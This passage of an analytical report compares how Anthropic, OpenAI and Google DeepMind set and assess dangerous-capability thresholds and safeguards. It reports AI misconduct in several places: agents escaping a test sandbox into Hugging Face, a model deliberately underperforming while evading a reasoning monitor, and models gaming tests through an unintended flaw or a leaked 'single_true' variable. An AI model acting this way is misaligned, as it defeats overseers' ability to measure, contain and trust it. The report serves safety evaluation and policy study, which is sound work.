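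The missing figure is a particular problem at Google DeepMind because its misuse CCLs refer to expected harm. Its CBRN level therefore works partly like a risk threshold, and the company needs to estimate the number of attackers and casualties as well as obtain laboratory results. It needs the same estimate to decide whether a model belongs at the CCL or only at the lower TCL.

OpenAI has a second document with a much lower threshold for severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May under the same title as Microsoft's policy, explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, which is about the level set in California's law. OpenAI uses three tiers for each of three risks.

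| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps no more than public resources do, or gives material help with known methods of attack | As High, but specifies substantial uplift to "small organizations" | As Critical |
| CBRN | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or lowers barriers for experts | As High | As Critical |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks, and reliably evades many kinds of monitoring | Beats the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

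The two definitions of harm differ widely in scale. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold for harm is 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money. Yet Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the wording of High and Critical almost exactly for cyber offence and CBRN.

A company that based its capability thresholds on the harm it wanted to prevent would normally set a lower threshold for an attack that kills 51 people than for one that kills thousands. OpenAI seems to have kept its descriptions of capability and paired them with a different definition of harm. That may be reasonable for a contagious pathogen, where the laboratory work is much the same however many people die. It's less convincing for a cyberattack, since an attacker could need much less capability to cause a billion dollars of damage than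 to cause hundreds of billions.

The boundary between Tier 1 and Tier 2 is unclear, and two assessors could easily assign the same answers to different tiers. The CBRN examples for Tier 1 include "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters" and unprompted troubleshooting of common failures. Those for Tier 2 include detailed, expert-like information that lets a non-specialist troubleshoot successfully.

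### What the model is compared with

All three companies measure uplift against a past baseline in at least one threshold. Google DeepMind compares each misuse threshold with a world without generative AI. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world limited to the best AI models of 2023. Its threshold for known weapons refers to significant help without specifying a baseline.

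The two years between OpenAI's baseline and Anthropic's probably make little difference, because no 2023 model came close to replacing a world-leading weapons specialist. Having a fixed baseline matters more than which year it is set in. In the worked example, the invented threshold was a rise in a novice's laboratory success rate from 1 percent to 11 percent. If four successive models raised the rate to 4, 7, 10 and 13 percent, a company that compared each model with existing tools would find a gain of only 3 percentage points each time, and never the 10 points needed to reach the threshold. Measured from the original 1 percent, the fourth model adds 12 points and crosses the threshold.

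Amazon's baseline of public research and existing tools could drift in this way if "existing tools" includes last year's models. A fixed baseline has the opposite fault, because it counts help that an attacker could already get free from another developer's model. Google DeepMind accounts for that help later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A fixed baseline also gets harder to test against every year. Researchers can stop a control group from using a chatbot during an experiment, but they can't easily find people who have learned nothing from one. If the control group does better than novices would have in 2021, the experiment understates the model's uplift.

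### Cyberattack

OpenAI's two cyber thresholds mostly describe what the model itself can do, without naming an attacker. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

The Critical threshold requires more skill and less human help. A model reaches it if, given suitable tools, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software maker) and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

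On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met this threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Tier 3, the top tier for cyber offence in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, has the same wording as Critical, so Astra would already have reached it. The EU's Code requires at least one tier that a model has not reached, so OpenAI probably needs to add a fourth, unless it has changed the tiers since May.

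Google DeepMind's threshold depends instead on whether a model's help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm at severe scale. Astra's skill would be strong evidence that it does, but the added harm also depends on who has access to such a model and how quickly defenders repair their systems. The company thinks automated defence could limit the damage if someone stole a model at this level, and cites this as a reason not to require costlier security. It has no TCL for cyberattacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

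Anthropic's RSP has no cyber threshold, but its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with California's law, has tiers that cover cyber offence. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5 should block requests linked to ransomware, malware and penetration testing, which legitimate security teams use to find weaknesses.

The omission still matters because Anthropic commits to analysing every threat listed in the RSP's table in each Risk Report and to discussing whether it has crossed the threshold. Cyber has no row, so Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for hacking, though it can. The omission also looks odd because the regulation Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would require frontier developers to test for four categories of risk, including offensive cyber operations.

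### Harmful manipulation

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if its conversations can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified, and if there is a reasonable prospect that this would cause additional harm at severe scale. The framework doesn't list the contexts.

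The 2023 beta of OpenAI's framework included levels for persuasion. The highest level covered content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI now leaves persuasion out because it doesn't fit the criteria for inclusion. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company instead relies on a document that sets out how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

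Persuasion probably fits least well with OpenAI's requirements that the risk be measurable and the harm immediate or irreversible. Google DeepMind does set a threshold, though it partly agrees about the pace of the harm. When it explains its choice of security level, it mentions that these scenarios unfold more slowly and that social defences are possible.

OpenAI had to return to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework, which lists harmful manipulation as a risk but has no tiers for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address the problem better than testing beforehand. This is a fair point about influence operations, which depend on fake accounts, targets and timing that a test of the model alone would miss. The argument is weaker for a model that is unusually persuasive in a single conversation, because researchers can test for that before release.

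Zvi accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but he doesn't think that excuses OpenAI. He also cites a response from OpenAI's own o3 model that called the company's argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category. That modest change seems right, because OpenAI created the Research Categories for dangers it can't yet measure well enough to track, and persuasion appears to be one of them.

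### Misaligned behaviour and loss of control

The companies diverge most over models that might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on both capability and usage. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to hide what they are doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

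The same model can therefore be above this threshold in one job and below it in another. A model that only answers customers' questions has little chance to tamper with a training run, but it might be able to if engineers gave it access to the training code. Anthropic could also bring a system back below the threshold by removing its access. Because a model can cross the threshold without further training, a company that assesses models only when they are new would miss the change.

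Google DeepMind's TCL depends on ability alone. The model must have enough situational awareness to discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, and enough stealth to get around basic oversight. It reaches the TCL when Google DeepMind can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Inconclusive tests therefore count against the model, whereas the company's weapons thresholds describe uplift the model actually provides. Google DeepMind ties the severe version of the danger to its thresholds for automated AI research.

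OpenAI addresses the problem mainly under cybersecurity. It warns that a model that reaches High in cybersecurity and can act alone for long periods might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, and the company could then lose its ability to track all other risks. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI does list one wider response, requiring a report on misalignment safeguards when a model reaches High or Critical in any category.

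OpenAI has some reason to look for the danger in cyber capabilities. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models. But a model could falsify the results of safety research without hacking anything, and a cyber threshold wouldn't catch that.

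The loss-of-control tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework cover deception more directly, although OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Tier 2 describes a model that can do expert-level work on long tasks and reliably evade many kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't explain where it would place a model with only one of these abilities. Google DeepMind's TCL requires a model to get past only basic oversight, so a model would probably reach it well before Tier 2.

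### One model under three frameworks

A hypothetical model raises novices' laboratory success rate with known pathogens from 1 percent to 30 percent. Specialists find its ideas for new pathogens useless. It is mediocre at hacking, can't hide anything from basic monitoring, and is available only as a public chatbot.

Anthropic would probably conclude that the model had crossed only its threshold for known weapons. Moving from 1 percent to 30 percent is significant help by most standards, but the model can't replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic might still have to argue about whether the model helps with deployment as well as production.

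OpenAI would rate the model High for biological and chemical capability, and Tier 2 for CBRN. Even if the model is poor at inventing pathogens, OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical without finding out whether the model could make a regulated pathogen by itself when connected to automated laboratory equipment.

Google DeepMind would need to estimate the harm. Under the earlier assumptions of ten attempts a year and a 10 percent chance of completing the other three steps, the model raises the overall chance of success from 0.1 percent to 3 percent. If each success kills 10,000 people, the model adds 10 × 0.029 × 10,000 = 2,900 expected deaths a year. That would very likely count as severe and put the model at the CBRN CCL.

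The three companies roughly agree in this case. The next table changes one fact of the case at a time and gives the most natural reading of each policy.

| Change to the example | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each success kills 30 people | Probably below the threshold, since the weapon isn't catastrophic | Probably still High, since the pathogen is a known biological threat | Probably the TCL only |
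| The model helps trained biologists but not novices | Below the threshold | Below High | Still the CCL if the biologists have modest resources and the harm is severe |
| The model can also make a known, regulated pathogen without human help | No additional threshold | Critical | No additional threshold |
| Free models already give the same help | Unclear, because this row has no stated baseline | Still High | Still the CCL |
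| The model can evade basic monitoring, and the company gives it access to training code | Probably crosses the misalignment threshold too | No additional High or Critical level | Probably reaches the stealth TCL too, with or without the access |

If each success kills 30 people, the model adds about 9 expected deaths a year. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins in the thousands, but its High threshold for biology specifies no number of deaths. OpenAI could apply the threshold literally, or decide that it wasn't meant to cover a pathogen that kills 30 people. The decision would be easier for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because their thresholds refer to the size of the harm.

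None of the three developers specifies a score at which help becomes "significant" or "meaningful", so a model that raised laboratory success from 1 percent to only 5 percent would be much harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no clear mapping between OpenAI's thresholds and specific tests or numbers. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

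## How a developer decides that a threshold has been reached

Developers don't publish pass marks, so they judge whether a model has crossed a threshold from several kinds of evidence. They follow roughly the same order. They determine that a model is due for assessment, draw out its full ability, run automated tests, and bring in experts and sometimes novices to see what they can do with it. If the results come near the threshold, they investigate further, and then a few senior people decide.

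### When a model is due

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, in force from May 2025, had unusually precise triggers for a full assessment. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better prompting methods had accumulated. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could also order a full assessment at any time. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

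Anthropic planned to measure effective compute by performance. If a model scored as well on relevant tests as its predecessor would have with four times the training computation, Anthropic would count that as a fourfold increase in effective compute, whether it came from more computation or better algorithms. It would use elapsed time to account for improvements in fine-tuning and prompting because it couldn't measure their effect precisely.

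Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first making it available outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. Google runs lighter checks on versions still in development, and it may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

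A developer can wait until just before release to assess a model if the danger is misuse by customers. That is too late if the model might cause harm while the company is still working on it, as in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public.

### How far a model can move between tests

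Testing at intervals works only if a model that passes one test can't become dangerous before the next. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a test at every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every three months. It also called for a safety buffer, so that a model that passed should stay below the threshold even if its effective compute then grew sixfold.

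How much time that allows depends on the pace of progress. Suppose that developers use five times as much computation for their largest training runs each year, and that better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. These are roughly the rates that Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and the time it takes to grow k-fold is

months = 12 × ln k ÷ ln 15.

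A fourfold rise takes 6.1 months and a sixfold rise takes 7.9 months, so the buffer would run out about 1.8 months after the next test was due. Under version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month, which would leave less than four weeks of the buffer. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumed yearly growth | Fourfold rise takes | Sixfold rise takes | Time left when the next test is due |
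|---|---|---|---|
| Computation 5x, algorithms unchanged | 10.3 months | 13.4 months | 3.0 months |
| Computation 5x, algorithms 3x | 6.1 months | 7.9 months | 1.8 months |
| Computation 10x, algorithms 5x | 4.3 months | 5.5 months | 1.2 months |

These rates are averages over years, and the increase within a single training run is much faster. If a run uses computation at a steady rate for four months, its total computation quadruples in the last three months and grows sixfold in about the last hundred days. A company that tested only finished models could start a run safely below the threshold and end it well above, so tests during training matter.

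A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to tell when a model is a factor of six away from a threshold. In an October 2024 entry in its policy's changelog, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. The company had also finished a round of tests three days late and left out some basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. The next version of the policy relied on informal forecasts and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it roughly doubles in three months and nearly quadruples in six.

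Anthropic argued that, for the time being, abilities improved fairly smoothly as models grew. That may be true of general ability, but scores in a single field can jump. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later. If a company tested every six months, the whole rise could have happened between two tests.

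### Getting the model to do its best

Testers can't rule out a danger unless they have tried about as hard as an attacker would. Anthropic told its testers to assume that attackers could steal the model or get around its refusals, and to test versions that had not been trained to be harmless. They also had to consider how much an attacker could improve the model with fine-tuning, expert prompting and scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a long task. Anthropic also left a margin for better methods that might appear in the months after a theft. Even after thorough testing, someone else may find a better prompt, so OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound on what the model can do.

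A model that refuses dangerous questions will also refuse some test questions, so its score understates its knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety testing report released with the model, therefore gives two scores for each of the four biology tests that OpenAI uses for its High threshold. One of the two is adjusted to count every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
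|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the indicative thresholds are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The threshold for tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up by working in a laboratory, is based on the experts' most common answers. On that test, the adjustment affects 16 of the 60 questions and moves Astra's score from well below the threshold to above it. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, instead excludes refused questions from its calculations. If all 16 were outright refusals, its method would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86 percent.

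Counting every refusal as correct helps a company avoid underestimating a model, but it is a poor way to compare models, because a model that refuses more often gets a higher adjusted score. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's reported results to the model's safety training. For the more advanced biology tests, OpenAI also ran a version trained to be helpful without refusing, which removes most of the need to guess how the model would have answered.

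No adjustment helps if a model does badly on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning detected fewer than 11 percent of the questions it deliberately got wrong. The same monitor detected nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it deliberately underperforms on real assessments. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert underperformance if Astra attempted it.

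Fixed tests also become less useful over time. In one cybersecurity task, OpenAI gave Astra a known software flaw to exploit. Astra failed, recalled a different published flaw, and broke in through that one. In a biology test, models had to pick the one working protein out of five. Some early versions of the model inferred that there was only one from a variable in the test environment with "single_true" in its name. OpenAI has retired that test, and it may retire two of the four in the table because models' scores are getting too close to the maximum.

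### Alert thresholds

Google also sets an alert threshold below each CCL, designed to go off if a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The alert can be based on expert opinion as well as test results. It has the same purpose as Anthropic's sixfold buffer but does not use a fixed number. When a model sets off the alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan.

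ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, reports in its summary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google kept its existing safeguards active.

The response plan may also include changing the alert threshold if Google finds that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable when the original test was too easy. But a company could also respond to each alert by making the next one harder to trigger, and outsiders would need to see the old and new thresholds to judge whether a change was justified.

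OpenAI's indicative thresholds work similarly. Astra's adjusted scores were above three of the four thresholds for High, so OpenAI treated the model as High "precautionarily", without claiming that a novice could build a weapon with its help.

### Showing an ability and ruling it out

A single success under fair conditions can show that a model has an ability, but failures are much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If a model fails 30 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Getting that upper limit down to 1 percent takes about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result covers only the methods the testers tried.

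A developer can save some of this work by testing only a bottleneck, as Microsoft does to rule out scenarios early. OpenAI does this for its Critical threshold in biology, where it considers designing new pathogens to be one of the bottlenecks. It gave Astra four prediction tasks that used harmless or indirect stand-ins for pathogen design, and Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how single mutations change the function of a human protein, where the threshold was 0.60.

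OpenAI says most of these thresholds were difficult to set, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The four tasks also don't cover the other route to Critical, which is making a regulated pathogen without human help.

Since ruling an ability out is so hard, it matters a great deal which way a company leans when its tests are inconclusive. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was safely below each threshold:

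- It had mapped the most likely and most serious threat models, and had left out none that carried substantial risk.
- Its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and the failures weren't due to faulty tests.
- Researchers with an attacker's resources couldn't get useful enough results out of the model.
- It had made a forecast, which could be informal, of how much further training and better methods would raise the scores before the next assessment.

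If Anthropic couldn't make the case that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The company expected that there might be a long period in which it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out that the model had crossed it.

### The cost of a mistake

A developer that strengthens safeguards whenever it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold will have some false alarms. These cost money and disrupt useful work. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security and work with no obvious connection to security. Missing a real crossing could do far more harm, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model once it discovers the mistake but can't recover stolen weights or undo an attack.

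The trade-off has a simple form. If a false alarm costs F and a missed crossing costs M, a company should treat the model as over the threshold when the probability that it has crossed is greater than

F ÷ (F + M).

If missing a crossing is 20 times as harmful as applying stronger safeguards too early, the company should act when the probability of a crossing reaches about 5 percent. Waiting until a crossing is more likely than not would make sense only if the two mistakes were equally harmful.

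The company bears most of the losses from a false alarm, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed crossing. A company that counted only a tenth of that harm would treat a missed crossing as 2 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20 times, and would wait to act until the probability of a crossing reached 33 percent. This incentive to delay is too strong to rely on the company's goodwill.

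Once a company has built the safeguards for a level, applying them to the next model as a precaution costs relatively little. OpenAI has treated models as High in biology since July 2025, and in September 2026 it still described the finding for Astra as a precaution that further laboratory studies might overturn. Because the safeguards are already running, the company has less reason to pay for a study that would settle the question.

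The decision is harder at levels whose safeguards are expensive or don't yet exist. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked.

### Who makes the decision

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's staff wrote up the evidence in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. If they chose to deploy the model, they first had to share the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the result. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often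 involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Outside testers supply evidence at all three companies, but company insiders decide whether it shows that a threshold has been reached. These insiders usually want to release the model, so the wording of their decision deserves as much attention as the capability level they assign.

### What developers have decided so far

| Date | Model | Level | What the developer concluded |
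|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, for weapons | Could not rule out the threshold |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Treated as High as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Could not rule out the threshold |
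| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Had reached the threshold |

Only the last of these is a finding that a model really had the ability in question.

Anthropic announced the first decision in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company had ruled out that earlier models had reached its CBRN threshold. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had reached the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that more than ten tests informed the decision, including expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, and attempts to get around DNA order screening.

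In one of those tests, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. This is a large effect, but the test measured only written plans. In the worked example, planning and getting materials were the easy steps, and laboratory work was the bottleneck.

OpenAI reasoned in much the same way two months later. In June 2025, it had warned that its models were approaching the High capability level in biology. When it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, it applied the High safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

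In December 2025, after a jump in capture-the-flag scores, OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High capability level in cybersecurity, Axios reported. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated that way. OpenAI's automated tests for the level included capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench, a set of known vulnerabilities. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both because they no longer distinguished between strong models.

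OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of internal testing, along with expert assessments, led the company to conclude on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It published this conclusion the next day, tightened its controls, and kept testing. Twenty-five days later it announced that Astra had reached that level.

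Astra had by then scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

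The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and a goal, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Experts supervised for safety but couldn't offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

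An outside assessment was less clear-cut. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's threshold specifies "many hardened real-world critical systems" or new strategies against hardened targets, and a sceptic could argue that a browser and an operating system are too few to count as "many".

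OpenAI was probably still right to declare that the model had reached the level, because its own experts had watched the model succeed. The failures in Irregular's tests don't disprove that, since a different set-up or more time might have changed the results. Irregular's results also show that people are bad at predicting which tasks will be difficult for a model. Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges that the company had labelled hard but only 30 percent of those labelled medium.

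OpenAI also rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical for cybersecurity in November 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That is clearly "many" vulnerabilities. However, researchers were using the model, and the first route to Critical requires it to work without human intervention.

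Google's latest determination, from October 2026, concerns Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the CCL and the TCL for CBRN weapons, and examines whether it recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed. According to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the summary in Google's shorter model card "cannot rule out various thresholds". Zvi also notes that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to realise it is being tested, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results.

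### A laboratory trial with novices

The biology decisions of 2025 all rested on the assumption that high scores and good written plans mean real help in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with both the internet and AI models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know which group each participant was in.

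Access to the models made no significant difference to the main result. Four participants (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks with AI, compared with five (6.6 percent) without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, but even that gap fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

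That interval includes both a moderate hindrance and more than a doubling. For the main result, a simple calculation puts the difference between the groups between 9 percentage points worse with AI and 6 points better. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the models were harmless. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

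Even so, it is the best evidence available on the gap between test scores and uplift, and the gap looks wide. A model can outscore most virologists on troubleshooting questions and still give a beginner little help, perhaps because the beginner doesn't know what to ask, can't describe what went wrong, or lacks the manual skill to follow good advice. This suggests the 2025 decisions may have been false alarms. They were still reasonable at the time, since nobody had these results and missing a real crossing could have done much more harm than a false alarm.

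The result is much weaker evidence about current models. No comparable trial with models from 2026 seems to have appeared, and this one was published about six months after its last experiments. By then, the developers had released stronger models than the ones it tested.

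## Safeguards that each level requires

A developer that decides a model has crossed a threshold, or can't rule it out, has to prevent theft and misuse of the model. Security has to be ready during training, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. Refusals and account checks matter only once somebody is using the model, and the first users are normally the company's own staff.

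Anthropic, OpenAI and Google require safeguards at different stages. For Anthropic, the table uses version 2.2 of its policy, which describes the ASL-3 safeguards in full.

| Level | During training | For internal use | For release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Full security standard | Access controls and monitoring | Full deployment standard |
| OpenAI, High | Security controls | Safeguards against misalignment in large-scale use, for cyber only | Safeguards against misuse, for biology and cyber |
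| OpenAI, Critical | No further development until OpenAI has specified a standard, then safeguards throughout | As during training | As during training |
| Google, misuse CCLs | Recommended security level | Nothing beyond normal controls | Safeguards and a safety case |
| Google, AI research CCLs | Recommended security level | Safeguards and a safety case for high-risk uses | Safeguards and a safety case |

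Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, once a model needed ASL-3 security, the company couldn't train another model of equal or greater ability until that security was in place. It planned to compare the two models during training and pause the run if the new one matched the old one's ability. Anthropic could resume training once it met the security standard, without also meeting the deployment standard, because customers don't use a model that is still in training.

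If Anthropic couldn't meet the whole standard immediately, it could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. It might block answers to questions in one field, pass those questions to a weaker model, or keep the weights on an isolated network. If that failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. This is close to the promise in Karnofsky's example, although Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to do this.

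Google requires no extra internal safeguards for its misuse levels, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model. For its AI research levels, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, because a misaligned model could do harm without reaching a customer.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap between these stages. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the break-in, but the agents were taking part in an internal test. Constantin reported that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's framework didn't clearly require monitoring either, because its safeguards against misalignment at High apply to large-scale internal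 deployment, and a test is arguably not a deployment.

### Security levels by threshold

Google and Anthropic both recommend security levels for the whole industry, and their own plans don't always match. OpenAI doesn't use RAND's scale.

| Threshold | Recommended for every developer | The company's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Google: CBRN, cyberattack and manipulation CCLs | SL2+ | SL2+, or security that Google judges adequate |
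| Google: accelerated AI research CCL | SL3 | SL3, or security that Google judges adequate |
| Google: automated AI research CCL | SL4 | SL4, or security that Google judges adequate |
| Google: both TCLs | No level | Security that Google judges adequate |
| Anthropic: known weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | ASL-3 or stronger |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Roughly SL4 | At least as strong as ASL-3 |
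| Anthropic: misaligned systems | No level | No level |
| Anthropic: automated research | Roughly SL4 | Research into much stronger security, with no level |
| OpenAI: High | No recommendation | OpenAI's own list of controls |
| OpenAI: Critical | No recommendation | Not specified in version 2 |

Google invented SL2+ to cover insiders and well-funded outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as the opportunistic hackers that SL2 is meant to stop. The additions might include:

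- a team that looks for insider threats, and background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- inspection of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes for any input that Google doesn't trust
- exercises in which testers imitate a patient, well-funded intruder
- a search for intruders around the clock, with staff ready to respond.

At SL3, Google may add measures that prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone and make it harder to move data out. At SL4, it may also isolate the weights and strengthen its data centres. These are examples, because Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the measures RAND lists under them, so two companies could both claim SL3 and protect their models quite differently.

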